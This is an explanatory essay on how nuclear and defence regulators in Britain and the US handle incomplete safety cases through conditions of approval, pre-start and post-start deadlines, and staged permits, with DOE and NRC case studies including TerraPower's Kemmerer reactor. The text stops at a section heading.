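# Conditional and staged approval when a safety case is incomplete

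## Safety cases, approvals and the gaps an approval can leave

A regulator usually has to approve a nuclear plant, an aircraft, a medicine or an offshore platform before it goes into use, and often has to decide before the safety analysis is finished. The two main ways to handle this are conditional approval and staged approval. In a conditional approval, the approver lets the activity go ahead but attaches binding requirements, each with a date or an event by which the operator must meet it. In a staged approval, the approver permits a limited part of the activity and decides on the rest after seeing how that part went. In many of these decisions, the approver is reviewing a safety case.

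A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. They list later adopters, including the car industry, healthcare and AI developers, and criticise the AI developers' safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release.

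A safety case applies only to the use and setting it states. The British Standards Institution's glossary entry *safety case* (2023) ties the argument to "a specific application in a specific operating environment" and refers readers to a specification for automated vehicle trials. For example, a case for running a driverless shuttle around a closed campus does not justify running it on a motorway.

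"Acceptably safe" also does not mean "free of risk". Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, apply a test set out in ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), where ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator must keep adding safety measures until the next one would require money, time or trouble grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Engineers call the risk that remains residual risk. If the operator has analysed a residual risk and the approver has accepted it, it is not a defect in the safety case. A gap is something the case should contain but omits or gets wrong.

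### A small example

ONR expects a reader to be able to follow a trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. One specimen claim, in ONR's *Safety cases* (2026), is that nuclear fuel stays intact as a barrier to the release of fission products, the radioactive fragments that splitting atoms leave behind, both in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate. The rest of the case might run like this, with details invented for illustration:

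- Claim: the metal cladding around the fuel stays intact in normal operation and when one coolant pump fails.
- Argument: the cladding fails only above a known temperature, and the other pumps keep it below that temperature.
- Evidence: temperature calculations for each fault, reports validating the computer code behind them, and laboratory tests on fuel rods.
- Assumption: the other pumps reach full flow within ten seconds.

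The claim depends on the assumption as much as on anything above it. If the pumps take twenty seconds, the claim may be false even if every calculation is correct.

*Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) procedure for equipment projects, ranks arguments by strength. Deductive arguments, whose conclusion the evidence already contains, come first. Inductive arguments, which extrapolate beyond the evidence, come second, and expert judgement or appeal to custom comes last. The fuel argument is inductive because it uses tests on some rods to support a claim about all of them. The MOD also wants people who know the subject to review a separate list of assumptions well before the full report reaches anyone for signature.

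A real safety case repeats this pattern many times. A case for low-risk equipment may fill only a few pages, while one for a nuclear licence is a hierarchy of documents, usually with one overall report at the top.

### Who writes it, who reviews it and what approval permits

The safety case belongs to the dutyholder, ONR's term for the organisation with the legal duty for safety, which is usually the operator. The dutyholder may hire contractors to write much of the case, but ONR still expects the dutyholder to understand it well enough to act on it, and to involve the people who will run and maintain the plant.

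British regulators' standard warning about safety cases is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 service personnel. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, found that operators at the aircraft's base, RAF Kinloss, did not know that the original Nimrod safety case existed. People could open the full safety case from only one computer terminal, on a contractor's premises. He also criticised the wider habit of paying consultants to produce safety cases for equipment they might never have seen.

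A safety case report goes through several levels of review, and a signature means something different at each. In MOD's terms, a person who agrees the report confirms that it fairly represents the situation as far as that person knows. A person who endorses it asserts that it meets policy and good practice. Only the person who authorises it accepts responsibility. An independent safety auditor may also examine it, and for some systems an outside regulator must approve it.

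ONR tells its inspectors to sample a safety case in proportion to the risk, so an approval records a judgement that the case is adequate, but the case may still contain errors. The project also remains responsible for safety after approval, since MOD states that following a regulator's regime does not transfer a project's safety responsibilities to the regulator.

An approval gives the operator permission for a defined activity within defined limits. In Britain that may be permission to pass a hold point, which ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) defines as a point beyond which the licensee may not proceed until ONR releases it. ONR can later modify or withdraw formal permissions. The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns nuclear weapons laboratories and other nuclear sites, and approves the safety analyses that its contractors write for them. According to DOE's *Report on Conditions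 of Approval* (2005), any condition DOE attaches becomes part of the facility's approved safety basis, which is the set of analyses and controls the contractor must operate within.

### Five kinds of gap

An incomplete safety case can be incomplete in quite different ways, and the difference governs what an approver can sensibly do about it.

| Kind of gap | Example |
|---|---|
| A control not yet installed | The case relies on a backup pump that is still at the factory. |
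| A claim without enough evidence | The case puts evacuation time at ten minutes, but nobody has held the drill. |
| An error in the analysis | A calculation uses the wrong coolant flow and understates the peak temperature. |
| A hazard nobody has identified | Lightning can reach the equipment along a cable that no analyst considered. |
| A fact that only operation can reveal | Nobody knows how fast a new type of seal wears over ten years of service. |

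The operator can list known gaps, such as a missing pump or a drill that has not been held, and the approver can name each one in a condition and specify when it is due. The wear of the seal is also a known question, but work before start-up cannot fully answer it. ONR allows a safety case prepared before operation to list matters that the operator cannot demonstrate until the next stage, provided the case justifies going ahead.

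The wrong flow rate and the unconsidered cable are harder to address, because an approver cannot write a condition requiring the operator to fix a mistake nobody knows about. Indirect defences include limiting the harm the system could do while the mistake remains unknown, and having competent people try to refute the safety case. MOD asks for such challenges throughout a system's life. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York whose work Haddon-Cave endorsed, thought the teams that produce safety cases too often lacked the skill to challenge them.

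An error or a missing hazard in the analysis is a worse problem for the approver than the late delivery of a pump, which leaves the rest of the analysis valid. Until a hazard is analysed, nobody knows which controls the plant needs, and a wrong calculation may undermine every conclusion that depends on it. DOE therefore lists missing hazards, and incorrect calculations that support the accident analysis, among its grounds for rejecting an analysis outright. Before the report that set out these grounds, DOE had no general criteria for rejection, and each site set its own.

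### The approver's five options

Full approval suits a case whose remaining risks the approver accepts. The other four answers all respond to a gap.

The approver may approve with conditions. At DOE's Livermore office, conditions mostly came from review comments that the reviewers could not settle before the approval was due. Some conditions called for further analysis of equipment, and others restricted what the facility could do. Restrictions also need scrutiny. MOD, which calls them caveats, has the responsible official ask how users will learn of them, who will enforce them, whether they create new hazards, and whether several of them might interact badly. For instance, a ban on using one pump might overload another.

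The approver may permit only one stage of a project. For a new British nuclear power station, the Office for Nuclear Regulation permits the first pour of safety-related concrete only after reviewing the site's pre-construction safety report (ONR, 2024). The developer can then build the station but must return to the regulator for permission to operate it.

An approval can also expire on a fixed date. The Amarillo Area Office, the DOE office that oversaw the Pantex nuclear weapons plant in Texas, reviewed a justification for continuing work on nuclear explosives despite questions about lightning. It approved the work until 1 April 2000, when a revision of the plant's main safety document had to replace the temporary justification. The office also attached conditions, including a 30-day deadline for producing a schedule to resolve the issues its reviewers had raised. The expiry date gave these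 conditions some force, because permission would lapse if the contractor did nothing.

Refusal is the last option, and reviewers probably object more often than the number of formal refusals suggests. DOE's office at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee reported that its staff resolved any ground for rejection with the contractor before the contractor submitted the final documents. A low refusal rate at such a site is weak evidence of whether the reviewers are lenient. Within MOD, a safety case can be valid even if its conclusion is that a system is not safe enough. Even then, the duty holder, the person who answers for the system in service, decides whether to use it, and senior officers may accept an otherwise unacceptable risk for reasons such as military necessity.

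These options fit some gaps better than others. A condition works for the pump at the factory because both sides can tell when it has been installed. For the seal, a time limit means someone must check the wear before operation continues. Permission for one small stage is the only option here that gives much protection against the unidentified hazard. It may keep the first accident small, but it does not identify the hazard.

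### Approving too early and approving too late

Approving a system too early may expose people to harm that further work would have prevented, while approving it too late withholds benefits such as electricity, a treatment or a safer replacement for something already in use. The harm from early approval is easier to see because an accident has identifiable victims and usually leads to an inquiry, whereas the benefits lost to delay tend to be spread across people who never learn what they missed.

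British safety law deliberately weights the two unequally. The law sets no fixed figure for "gross disproportion", but ONR cites factors that John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive, suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. For risks to the public, these were about two where the risk is low and about ten where it is higher. At a factor of ten, a measure that would avert £1 million of expected harm remains compulsory until it costs roughly £10 million. Profit that an operator loses while its station stands idle may count towards that cost, but ONR understands that it cannot lawfully weigh wider benefits such as decarbonisation or "keeping the lights on". It can therefore take full account of how a delay affects safety, but much less account of the electricity lost.

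Delaying approval of a replacement can carry a large safety risk when an older system or analysis is already in use. Until the replacement is approved, the activity continues under the old system, or under the old analysis and its controls.

Before 2005, DOE's office at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, had to decide whether to approve a deficient safety analysis for one facility. The facility was already operating under an approved analysis that had missed numerous hazards, lacked some necessary controls and allowed operations that reviewers had since found unsafe. The laboratory submitted a new analysis, which still had numerous deficiencies after several rounds of revision. The office approved it with significant conditions and completely rewritten operating requirements, because it judged that operating under this combination would be much safer than continuing under the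 old analysis. DOE presented the decision as a reduction in overall risk.

That reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but the account comes from the office that made the decision and rests on judgement, with no measurement of risk before and after. The office also did not list the remaining deficiencies, so an outsider cannot tell whether any of them met DOE's grounds for rejection. The argument also holds only if the old activity would otherwise continue. If the approver can shut it down, shutdown should be one of the options compared. ONR expects an operator to stop when risks become intolerable, unless there is no safer alternative. Sometimes there is none. A store of radioactive waste, for example, stays hazardous after work in it ends. A wholly new system has no predecessor, so refusing it leaves nobody exposed to an older danger of the same kind, and this argument for approving an imperfect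 analysis does not apply.

Replacing a safety analysis is still slow at Los Alamos. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that oversees such sites, reviewed a new analysis for the laboratory's plutonium facility, the facility's first to be written to a 2014 DOE standard. The board's *Review of the Los Alamos Plutonium Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2025) reports that the contractor had submitted a draft in April 2024 and that DOE's field office had still not approved it in August 2025. The delay shows that a facility can keep relying on an earlier analysis for a long time, but it doesn't show that the earlier analysis was unsafe.

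When an approver accepts an imperfect case, each gap still needs a deadline, and it matters most whether that deadline falls before or after the system starts. ONR's general rule is that, before a risk exists, the safety case should show how the operator will control the associated hazard. A pump needed to cool the fuel on the first day must therefore be in place by then, while a clearer description of its maintenance history might wait for the next revision of the case. DOE calls requirements due before startup pre-start conditions and those due afterward post-start conditions. ONR counts it as a symptom of a poor case when an operator leaves a readily fixable shortfall to a later plan "with uncertain timescales".

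## Conditions due before operation and conditions due before the next revision

The terms "pre-start" and "post-start" come from the system DOE uses to approve nuclear facilities that its contractors run. Part 830 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations governs this system. Its safety-analysis rules apply to facilities in three hazard categories, of which Category 1 is the most hazardous. A facility's category depends on how much radioactive material it holds and how much harm a release could do.

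### How a condition becomes binding

The contractor first writes a documented safety analysis, the core of the safety case. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020), a rule that amended Part 830, defines this as an analysis of the extent to which a facility can operate safely, including the conditions, boundaries and hazard controls that make it safe. The contractor uses the analysis to derive technical safety requirements, which are limits that staff must observe every day, such as a cap on the amount of plutonium in a room or a minimum frequency for testing an alarm. For a new facility, the contractor writes a preliminary analysis before the full one. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Statement of Safety Basis Policy*, DOE must approve the preliminary analysis before the contractor buys components or starts construction, although DOE may allow limited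 work earlier.

The safety basis approval authority, a Department of Energy (DOE) official, then appoints a review team. *Review and Approval of Nuclear Facility Safety Basis and Safety Design Basis* (DOE-STD-1104-2016) sets out the rules for this stage. The team's leader must have had no responsibility for preparing the analysis. DOE admits in the standard that full separation is impossible because it both operates and regulates these facilities.

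Reviewers once sent contractors large numbers of comments without having to justify them, and contractors had to resolve them all, even contradictory ones. Under the current standard, a reviewer who raises a significant issue should explain how it would undermine the safety basis and whether the contractor has to resolve it before approval. The approval authority settles disputes, and DOE may approve an analysis even if a minority opinion recommends refusal.

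DOE records its decision in a safety evaluation report, which covers whether the analysis is sufficient, how far the contractor has met Part 830, why DOE is approving the safety basis, and any conditions of approval. Under *DOE approval of safety basis* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a contractor may not start operating a new facility, or a major modification of an existing one, until DOE has issued the report.

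The conditions in the report change the safety basis. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires the contractor to incorporate any changes, conditions or hazard controls that DOE directs, and DOE can enforce Part 830 with civil and criminal penalties. A contractor that ignores a condition therefore breaks a nuclear safety rule, which gives DOE much more leverage than a promise to fix something later would.

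### Sorting conditions by due date

At a facility that is already running, the contractor must meet pre-start conditions before implementing the new safety basis. DOE reported in 2005 that post-start conditions were often due at the next annual update, because Part 830 at the time required DOE to review and approve a new version of every analysis each year.

Pantex, the weapons plant in Texas, had a procedure for separating pre-start conditions from post-start conditions. Reviewers first looked for reasons to refuse approval, such as an incomplete hazard analysis. If they found none, they examined the equipment and the controls. Any problem there that DOE could fix by directing a change became a pre-start condition, and every other issue in the safety evaluation report became a post-start condition. Pantex defined post-start conditions as issues with no impact on safety, but under this procedure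 an issue could become one either because reviewers had judged it harmless or because no directed change would fix it. DOE's Richland office, at the Hanford site in Washington State, described its post-start conditions more cautiously, as relevant over the long run but not necessary before implementation.

At Sandia, a weapons laboratory, DOE's office told the contractor to complete every condition by the next annual update. The office had no formal system for tracking conditions in the meantime. The team that reviewed each update checked whether the contractor had closed the previous round's conditions. The office gave the example of a site-wide study of aircraft crashes that was under way. Each facility would receive a condition to add a summary to its own analysis when the study was finished or at the next annual update, whichever came first. This approach takes little work and gives every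 condition a date, but a contractor could neglect a condition for most of a year before a DOE reviewer was due to check it.

Pantex had gone further and postponed all its post-start conditions to keep the safety documents stable while the plant put new technical safety requirements into practice. DOE expected that work to finish during 2005 and the conditions to close at the following annual update. The postponement made some sense, since people learning new limits do not benefit from a document that keeps changing. But it was harmless only if the post-start conditions had no bearing on safety, and the sorting procedure did not establish that.

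Other offices handled missed deadlines differently. At the Office of River Protection, which manages tank waste at Hanford, missing the deadline for a condition on construction could in theory stop work, but in practice the office had always extended the date. It said it approved changes to due dates when the contractor adequately justified them, but a contractor who has only seen extensions has little reason to fear a stoppage. Livermore's reviewers of environmental cleanup facilities were stricter and treated an annual update that ignored an earlier condition as grounds for rejection. If the contractor had tried to satisfy the condition but fallen short, they carried it forward.

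Conditions can also close quickly. When DOE approved the safety analysis for Hanford's tank farms on 31 July 2003, it attached conditions for comments that reviewers had not resolved. By 17 October, reviewers had verified that all the conditions were complete. The office had no written procedure for this, but it kept a list of the conditions, and the reviewer responsible for each one initialled a form.

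The annual cycle does not suit every activity. In Nevada, DOE approved subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. An experiment could take place less than six weeks after its safety analysis was approved. A condition due at the next annual update would come too late to protect anyone, so any condition that matters to an experiment's safety has to be met before the experiment starts.

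### Hundreds of open conditions

DOE wrote its 2005 report in response to a letter from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2005). The board had reviewed many safety analyses over two years and reported that open conditions at some sites numbered "on the order of hundreds". Some conditions concerned significant deficiencies in the hazard analysis or controls. DOE had no specific criteria for writing, tracking or closing conditions, and the board gave it 90 days to explain what each site was doing.

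In its letter, the board did not name the sites or give figures for how many facilities shared the hundreds of conditions or how long they had been open. DOE's reply contains no count either, but it shows that a backlog was avoidable at some places. Rocky Flats and Miamisburg, two sites then closing down, had no outstanding conditions. Neither did the tritium facilities at Savannah River, where DOE staff found no conditions in seven safety evaluation reports going back to 1999.

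In its 2016 standard, the Department of Energy treats many conditions on a single analysis as a possible sign of a fundamental flaw, and tells reviewers to look for issues that the contractor must correct before approval. One reason is that reviewers check only part of an analysis. Suppose they examine a fifth of the accident calculations and find four errors. If that fifth is typical, the unchecked calculations contain about sixteen more errors, which conditions written for the first four would not correct.

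A long list of conditions also makes the safety basis harder to use. Operators have to read the analysis and the conditions together, and one condition may invalidate a page that another relies on. Someone must then verify that each condition has been met, often while the facility is running.

Still, the number of conditions alone is weak evidence about the quality of the contractor's analysis. Thorough reviewers will write more conditions than careless ones, and an office that settles its disagreements before the formal submission, as the tank farms office did after 2003, will attach hardly any. This may be why DOE set no numerical limit. When the count is high, the approver should re-examine how the contractor carried out the analysis, including the parts with no conditions attached.

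### Writing, tracking and closing a condition

DOE promised the board new guidance, with proposed revisions to its standard by December 2005. The current edition, dated December 2016, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Several of the important limits on conditions are only recommendations.

The Department of Energy requires each condition to have a closure date or a milestone, and recommends that the approval authority avoid conditions that run for extended periods. If a restriction is going to last, the contractor should build it into the analysis. The safety evaluation report should state what the contractor must do and by when, the reason for the condition, and why operating in the meantime still protects workers and the public adequately. The last explanation is useful because the approver has to defend the interim period as well as the eventual repair.

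Sometimes the interim period is safe only with a temporary substitute for a missing control, which DOE calls a compensatory measure. DOE offers two examples:

- The safety analysis requires a fire barrier that nobody has installed yet, so the facility uses a fire watch, a person who patrols for signs of fire.
- Workers repackaging material in gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets with gloves fitted into the walls, wear respirators for a defined period until the contractor completes a design correction.

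Both are easy cases because the contractor has analysed the hazard, knows which permanent control will deal with it, and has a substitute available on the first day. But both substitutes depend on people, who can miss a smouldering cable on patrol or fit a mask badly. DOE generally prefers engineered controls to administrative ones, which is a good reason to keep the substitution short. The safety evaluation report must spell out any compensatory measure, which then becomes part of the safety basis, so a facility that ends its fire watch early is operating outside its approval.

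If DOE uses the safety evaluation report to direct a change to the technical safety requirements, the contractor must always make that change before operating under the new safety basis.

DOE's site staff must confirm that the contractor has a documented process for tracking each condition to closure, verifying the closure, reporting it to DOE and managing conditions that remain open. Site staff must also assess progress periodically and make sure that the next update of the analysis or of the technical safety requirements explains why each closed condition was satisfied. Reviewers of a later update should either close the old conditions or explain why they are still open.

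These rules address the board's complaint that DOE had no criteria, but they rely heavily on the contractor. In 2005, DOE said its own personnel were responsible for verifying the closure of most conditions. The tracking rules in the 2016 standard require DOE staff to check the contractor's process and progress, but do not expressly require them to inspect the physical work, such as a new fire barrier.

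### Faults that a condition may not cover

A condition of approval can usually repair a fault near the end of a safety analysis, but not one near the beginning, because each step builds on the one before. Analysts start with a description of the facility and use it to find the hazards. They then work out what accidents those hazards could cause and choose controls to prevent or limit them. The technical safety requirements then keep the controls working.

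DOE's grounds for refusal mostly follow this logic. In the 2016 standard the Department of Energy gives these examples of faults that preclude approval:

- too little information to support reasonable assurance of adequate protection;
- failure to follow Part 830 or the chosen method of analysis, without an approved exemption;
- significant issues that would prevent a successful technical review;
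- a description of the facility too thin for an analyst to identify all the hazards;
- a hazard analysis or accident analysis that is incomplete or has significant errors;
- deficient controls that neither conditions nor directed changes can put right.

DOE approves a safety basis only if there is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection." If the information needed to meet that test is missing, a condition requiring it later would have DOE certify the facility before knowing whether it should.

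DOE also gives the example of a spent nuclear fuel store whose mission includes cutting fuel elements into smaller pieces, but whose safety analysis omits the cutting. DOE would find that analysis unacceptable. If the contractor had analysed the cutting and the reviewers only wanted one more control, a condition might be enough.

A condition also must not permit a facility to operate outside its approved safety basis or conflict with the law or an applicable code. For example, DOE could not accept an accident analysis that covers twenty drums of waste and then use a condition to allow thirty.

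DOE's instruction that reviewers "should not" use conditions to approve fundamentally flawed analyses is weakly worded, because the standard treats "should" as a recommendation and gives the grounds for refusal only as examples. An approval authority therefore has room to decide that a particular flaw is not fundamental.

### What changed in 2020 and what stayed the same in 2026

Closing conditions at the next annual update depended on DOE reviewing and approving that update. On 18 November 2020, an amendment to Part 830 ended the requirement for annual approval. A contractor must still give DOE the current analysis each year, or a letter stating that nothing has changed, but DOE may limit its review to checking that the submission reflects changes handled during the year.

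Those changes go through DOE's unreviewed safety question process. When a contractor proposes a change or discovers something unexpected, it compares the situation with the approved analysis. If an accident could become more likely or more severe, if a new type of accident becomes possible, or if the analysis itself may be inadequate, the contractor has an unreviewed safety question. It must get DOE's approval before taking any action that involves one.

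Several commenters on the proposal feared that the Department of Energy (DOE) would find it harder to protect the public, and doubted that it had properly assessed the problem it wanted to solve. DOE agreed that the unreviewed safety question process would matter more and said it intended this. DOE would now decide whether to approve a significant change when a contractor proposed it, and would no longer spend effort each year on changes it had already approved. It also kept its power to review an analysis or direct changes to it at any time.

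This is a reasonable answer for changes, but it does not cover open conditions, because a contractor that neglects a condition proposes no change. The contractor could submit the annual letter without needing an approval that would require a reviewer to ask about the unfinished work. It would still be in breach of the condition, and DOE's periodic assessments might catch that, but the fixed yearly check that Sandia relied on is no longer required. A condition written today is safer if it has a calendar date and names a DOE official who must verify that it has been met.

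The Department of Energy (DOE) saw that its standard no longer matched the regulation. Its *Project Justification Statement for Revising DOE-STD-1104-2016* proposed a change to the section on annual updates that was narrow enough to process quickly. Nearly six years after the amended rule took effect, DOE's website still lists the 2016 edition as current, and that edition states that annual updates undergo DOE review and approval.

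DOE revised related rules in 2025 and 2026. DOE's *Facility Safety* (2026), an order dated 5 August, replaced a 2012 order and still requires DOE staff to review safety analyses under DOE-STD-1104-2016. Under the new order, the safety basis approval authority has 14 days to decide on a request for an exemption from the order, and may accept alternatives to listed standards, including DOE-STD-1104-2016. On this wording, the official who approves a facility's safety analysis may also approve a departure from the rules for approving it. DOE's *DOE-STD-1271-2025* (2025), a separate standard, has a similar 14-day provision for exemptions, which the Office of Nuclear Energy's own approval authority decides.

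As part of a wider deregulation effort, the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set expiry dates for many DOE regulations but not for Part 830. DOE's stated concern was that contractors might not take on its work if Part 830 could lapse, because the regulation supports the federal indemnity scheme for nuclear incidents, which protects contractors from liability and provides for people who are injured. More change may be coming, as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *DOE Standards of Interest to the DNFSB* (2026) includes an order called *Nuclear Safety Basis*, with its date still to be determined.

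### When the analysis in force is worse

The Los Alamos approval is the hardest case for these rules. DOE's office there accepted an analysis with numerous deficiencies because the analysis in force was worse. DOE wrote in 2005 that its offices sometimes used conditions to move ahead with an analysis that fell below the standard it wanted but was substantially better than the existing one. It said it generally required the contractor in such cases to act on the conditions before the next annual update.

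Part 830 supports this reasoning. Until DOE approves an updated analysis for an existing facility, the contractor must keep working under the previously approved analysis, so refusing the update does not stop the work.

The trade-off can be written down. Let A be the expected harm per year under the old analysis, B the harm under the flawed new analysis with its conditions, and C the harm under a fully corrected analysis. If DOE refuses, the corrected analysis arrives after t years. If DOE approves, harm falls from A to B at once, but the pressure on the contractor eases and the corrected analysis arrives s years later than it otherwise would. Approval does less harm when:

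(A − B) × t > (B − C) × s

In an invented example where A is 10, B is 4, C is 3 and t is one year, approval is better unless it delays the corrected analysis by more than six years. If the new analysis is only slightly better than the old one, so that B is 8, a delay of about five months is enough to make refusal better. The argument for approving a flawed analysis is strongest when the improvement is large and the deadlines are firm. B is especially hard to estimate because a hazard missing from the new analysis raises the true value of B but not the calculated one.

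One objection is that DOE's present grounds for refusal contain no exception for an analysis that improves on its predecessor. DOE's approval is supposed to mean that it has reasonable assurance of adequate protection, and an analysis can be much better than a very bad one without providing that assurance. A flawed analysis also becomes the baseline for the unreviewed safety question process. If it wrongly describes an operation as harmless, the contractor may judge later changes to that operation harmless too.

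The comparison between the old analysis and the new one also leaves out an option. DOE could have directed better controls into the old safety basis without approving the new analysis, a power it already had under Part 830 in 2005. It could also have used a temporary justification for continued operation, as the Amarillo office did for lightning at Pantex. Part of the safety gain at Los Alamos presumably came from the rewritten technical safety requirements, and DOE might have imposed many of those directly. DOE may well have needed a better analysis than the old one to know which controls to impose, but the report does not record whether the office considered this option.

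The Department of Energy (DOE) now has a more careful procedure for a related problem: some existing facilities have no workable way of keeping the estimated radiation dose to a person off site below 25 rem, DOE's guideline for its worst accidents. A senior headquarters official must approve these cases, with the agreement of a central technical authority. The contractor must set out the likelihood and consequences of the accident, planned improvements with a schedule, and the available alternatives with their costs and benefits to the public. The procedure does not cover incomplete hazard analyses, but an office that wants to approve one because the analysis it would replace is worse could reasonably follow the same steps.

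On balance, the Los Alamos argument is a good one for an existing facility whose work cannot safely stop, provided the approver compares all the options in writing and requires the most important new controls to be in place before operation starts.

### Five findings from an invented review

The following example is invented. A contractor has built a new facility to repackage drums of plutonium-contaminated waste, and DOE's reviewers have five findings:

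1. The accident analysis assumes at most twenty drums in the packing room, but the draft technical safety requirements allow thirty.
2. The maintenance chapter cites a site manual that the contractor has since replaced. Reviewers compared the two manuals and found identical inspection requirements.
3. The permanent air monitors for the packing room are three months late. Portable monitors with the same alarm setting are available.
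4. Nobody knows how quickly glovebox gloves will wear when workers handle the sharp scrap in these drums.
5. The hazard analysis does not consider hydrogen, which can build up in sealed drums as radiation breaks down plastic and moisture.

The drum limit requires a pre-start condition. The analysis supports twenty drums, so the contractor must correct the limit in the technical safety requirements before the first drum arrives.

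The contractor can correct the citation to the outdated manual in the next revision. The inspections are the same, so nobody is at greater risk while the chapter cites the old title. DOE should still set a date for the correction, because the contractor might otherwise skip next year's revision and send a letter stating that nothing has changed.

Because the permanent monitors are late, the contractor puts portable ones in the packing room before work begins as a compensatory measure, checks their alarms every shift and installs the permanent ones by a fixed date. If no suitable portable monitors existed, installing the permanent ones would become a pre-start condition.

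The gloves need both kinds of condition. Before starting, the contractor could commit to changing them every week, which is much shorter than the shortest glove life seen in similar work. After fifty drums, it would stop, inspect the used gloves and report to DOE before continuing. The pause limits how many workers rely on gloves whose wear rate is unknown, much as staged trials of medical devices limit the number of patients exposed.

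The analysis omits the hydrogen hazard, which is a reason to refuse approval. An explosion in a drum might injure workers, start a fire or damage the ventilation, and the contractor has analysed none of this. Approval on condition that the contractor study hydrogen by the next revision would let workers open the drums before anyone knew which controls they needed. DOE should return the whole analysis, and the contractor should address the other four findings before resubmitting it.

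If the facility were already running under an older analysis that also left out hydrogen, returning the new analysis would not stop workers from opening drums. DOE would have to act on the old safety basis, for instance by banning work on unvented drums until the contractor had analysed the hazard.

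## Permission for one stage at a time in nuclear power

DOE's conditions of approval mostly deal with faults in a contractor's otherwise finished analysis. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, can let a company start building a reactor while large parts of the safety analysis do not yet exist. The company then needs a second NRC approval before it can operate the reactor.

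### Two decisions about one reactor

The two steps come from the Atomic Energy Act. Under the section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Construction permits and operating licenses*, an acceptable applicant first receives a construction permit. To get one, the company submits a preliminary safety analysis report, which explains what the design must achieve and gives its general arrangement, main materials and approximate dimensions. The final safety analysis report, submitted later with the application for an operating licence, analyses the finished design and the plant as built.

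Section 50.35 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations allows the NRC to issue a permit on incomplete information. In the text published by FindLaw, a legal reference website, the Commission must make four findings:

1. The applicant has described the proposed design, including the main engineering criteria and the major features that protect the public.
2. The final safety analysis report will supply the missing technical information, which "can reasonably be left for later consideration".
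3. The applicant has described any safety features that still need research, and will carry out a research programme reasonably designed to resolve the safety questions about them.
4. There is reasonable assurance that the applicant will resolve those questions by the latest date it has given for completing construction, and that it can build and operate the plant at that site without undue risk to the public.

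To make the fourth finding, the NRC needs good reason to expect a satisfactory answer on whether a new component works before construction ends, but it does not yet need proof. The second finding leaves more to judgement, because the regulation does not list the kinds of information that can be supplied later.

A permit does not approve the safety of any design feature unless the applicant asks for that approval and the NRC writes it into the permit. A company that wants more certainty can therefore finish part of the design early and ask the NRC to approve it. Before issuing an operating licence, the NRC must have the complete final report and find reasonable assurance that operating the plant will not endanger the public.

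### What Kemmerer left for later

TerraPower's plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, shows how much a company can defer. Liquid sodium will cool the reactor, and tanks of molten salt will store its heat. According to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026), the stored heat can temporarily raise the plant's output from 345 to 500 megawatts. TerraPower applied for a permit to build the plant in March 2024. The NRC issued it on 9 March 2026, and construction had begun by late April.

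NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025) explains why the staff thought the application was ready for a permit. These were some of the main gaps:

| Subject | What the NRC staff had | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Accident risk | An assessment of accidents that start with failures inside the plant | Earthquakes, internal fires and floods, and high winds |
| Heat exchangers between sodium and salt | A conceptual design | Research on how the two react, and a final design |
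| Sodium fires | Preliminary prevention and protection features | The final fire protection design |
| Structural materials | A research programme | Results on how the materials perform in service |
| Bedrock | Geotechnical studies of the site | A detailed map of the rock exposed by excavation |

The unfinished risk assessment matters more at Kemmerer than it would at an older plant. TerraPower used estimates of accident frequency and consequences to decide which accidents the design must withstand and which equipment needs the strictest treatment, and Kemmerer is the first US power reactor whose whole application is based on this method. Some of those decisions may change when TerraPower adds earthquakes to the assessment.

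Before the earthquake results were available, the staff examined how TerraPower classified equipment for earthquakes, considered several failures in the same earthquake, and estimated the radiation doses if nothing reduced the release. TerraPower then revised its earthquake requirements for some equipment and for piping that contains sodium. This is a sensible way to handle a missing probability, because a pessimistic estimate of the consequences can still show which parts need more protection.

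The application listed seven research items, including the performance of the air-cooling system and the grapple that moves fuel inside the reactor vessel. TerraPower expects to finish all seven before construction ends, which it says will be no later than 28 February 2031.

The staff proposed six permit conditions. TerraPower's subsidiary must:

- map the rock in excavations for safety-related structures and report on the excavations;
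- tell the NRC when the panel that weighs the final risk assessment and safety analysis has convened;
- identify, before construction starts, who is responsible for overseeing quality assurance;
- report every year on sodium-salt research;
- report every year on research into structural materials;
- submit a complete assessment of how important materials could degrade, by the end of 2026.

Only the quality assurance condition explicitly has to be met before construction. The same people held key positions at TerraPower and its subsidiary, and the staff wanted those checking quality to be sufficiently independent of cost and schedule pressures.

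The staff called all six conditions "confirmatory", meaning that they could make their findings without evaluating the results. Yet later in the same document they wrote that some findings required the conditions. If a finding depends on a condition, failing to meet that condition undermines the permit, whereas a late confirmatory report may only breach the reporting schedule. The staff's finding that the subsidiary met the NRC's rules on organisation seems to depend on the quality assurance condition, because they included the condition to support it.

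The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of technical experts that reviews applications, supported the permit. It also listed matters that needed special attention before the plant could receive an operating licence, including tests of the passive cooling, protection against sodium fires, earthquake design and the size of the safety margins. These matters are central to the reactor's safety, so the committee's support for construction is fairly weak evidence that the finished plant should operate.

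The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) authorised the permit and noted that this did not approve the design. The commissioners put nine written questions to the staff and the company, but they did not repeat the technical review. They checked whether the record gave the staff's findings logical and factual support. Nobody had petitioned to intervene, so the decision about what could wait rested largely on the staff's judgement.

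### Agreeing on the tests before construction

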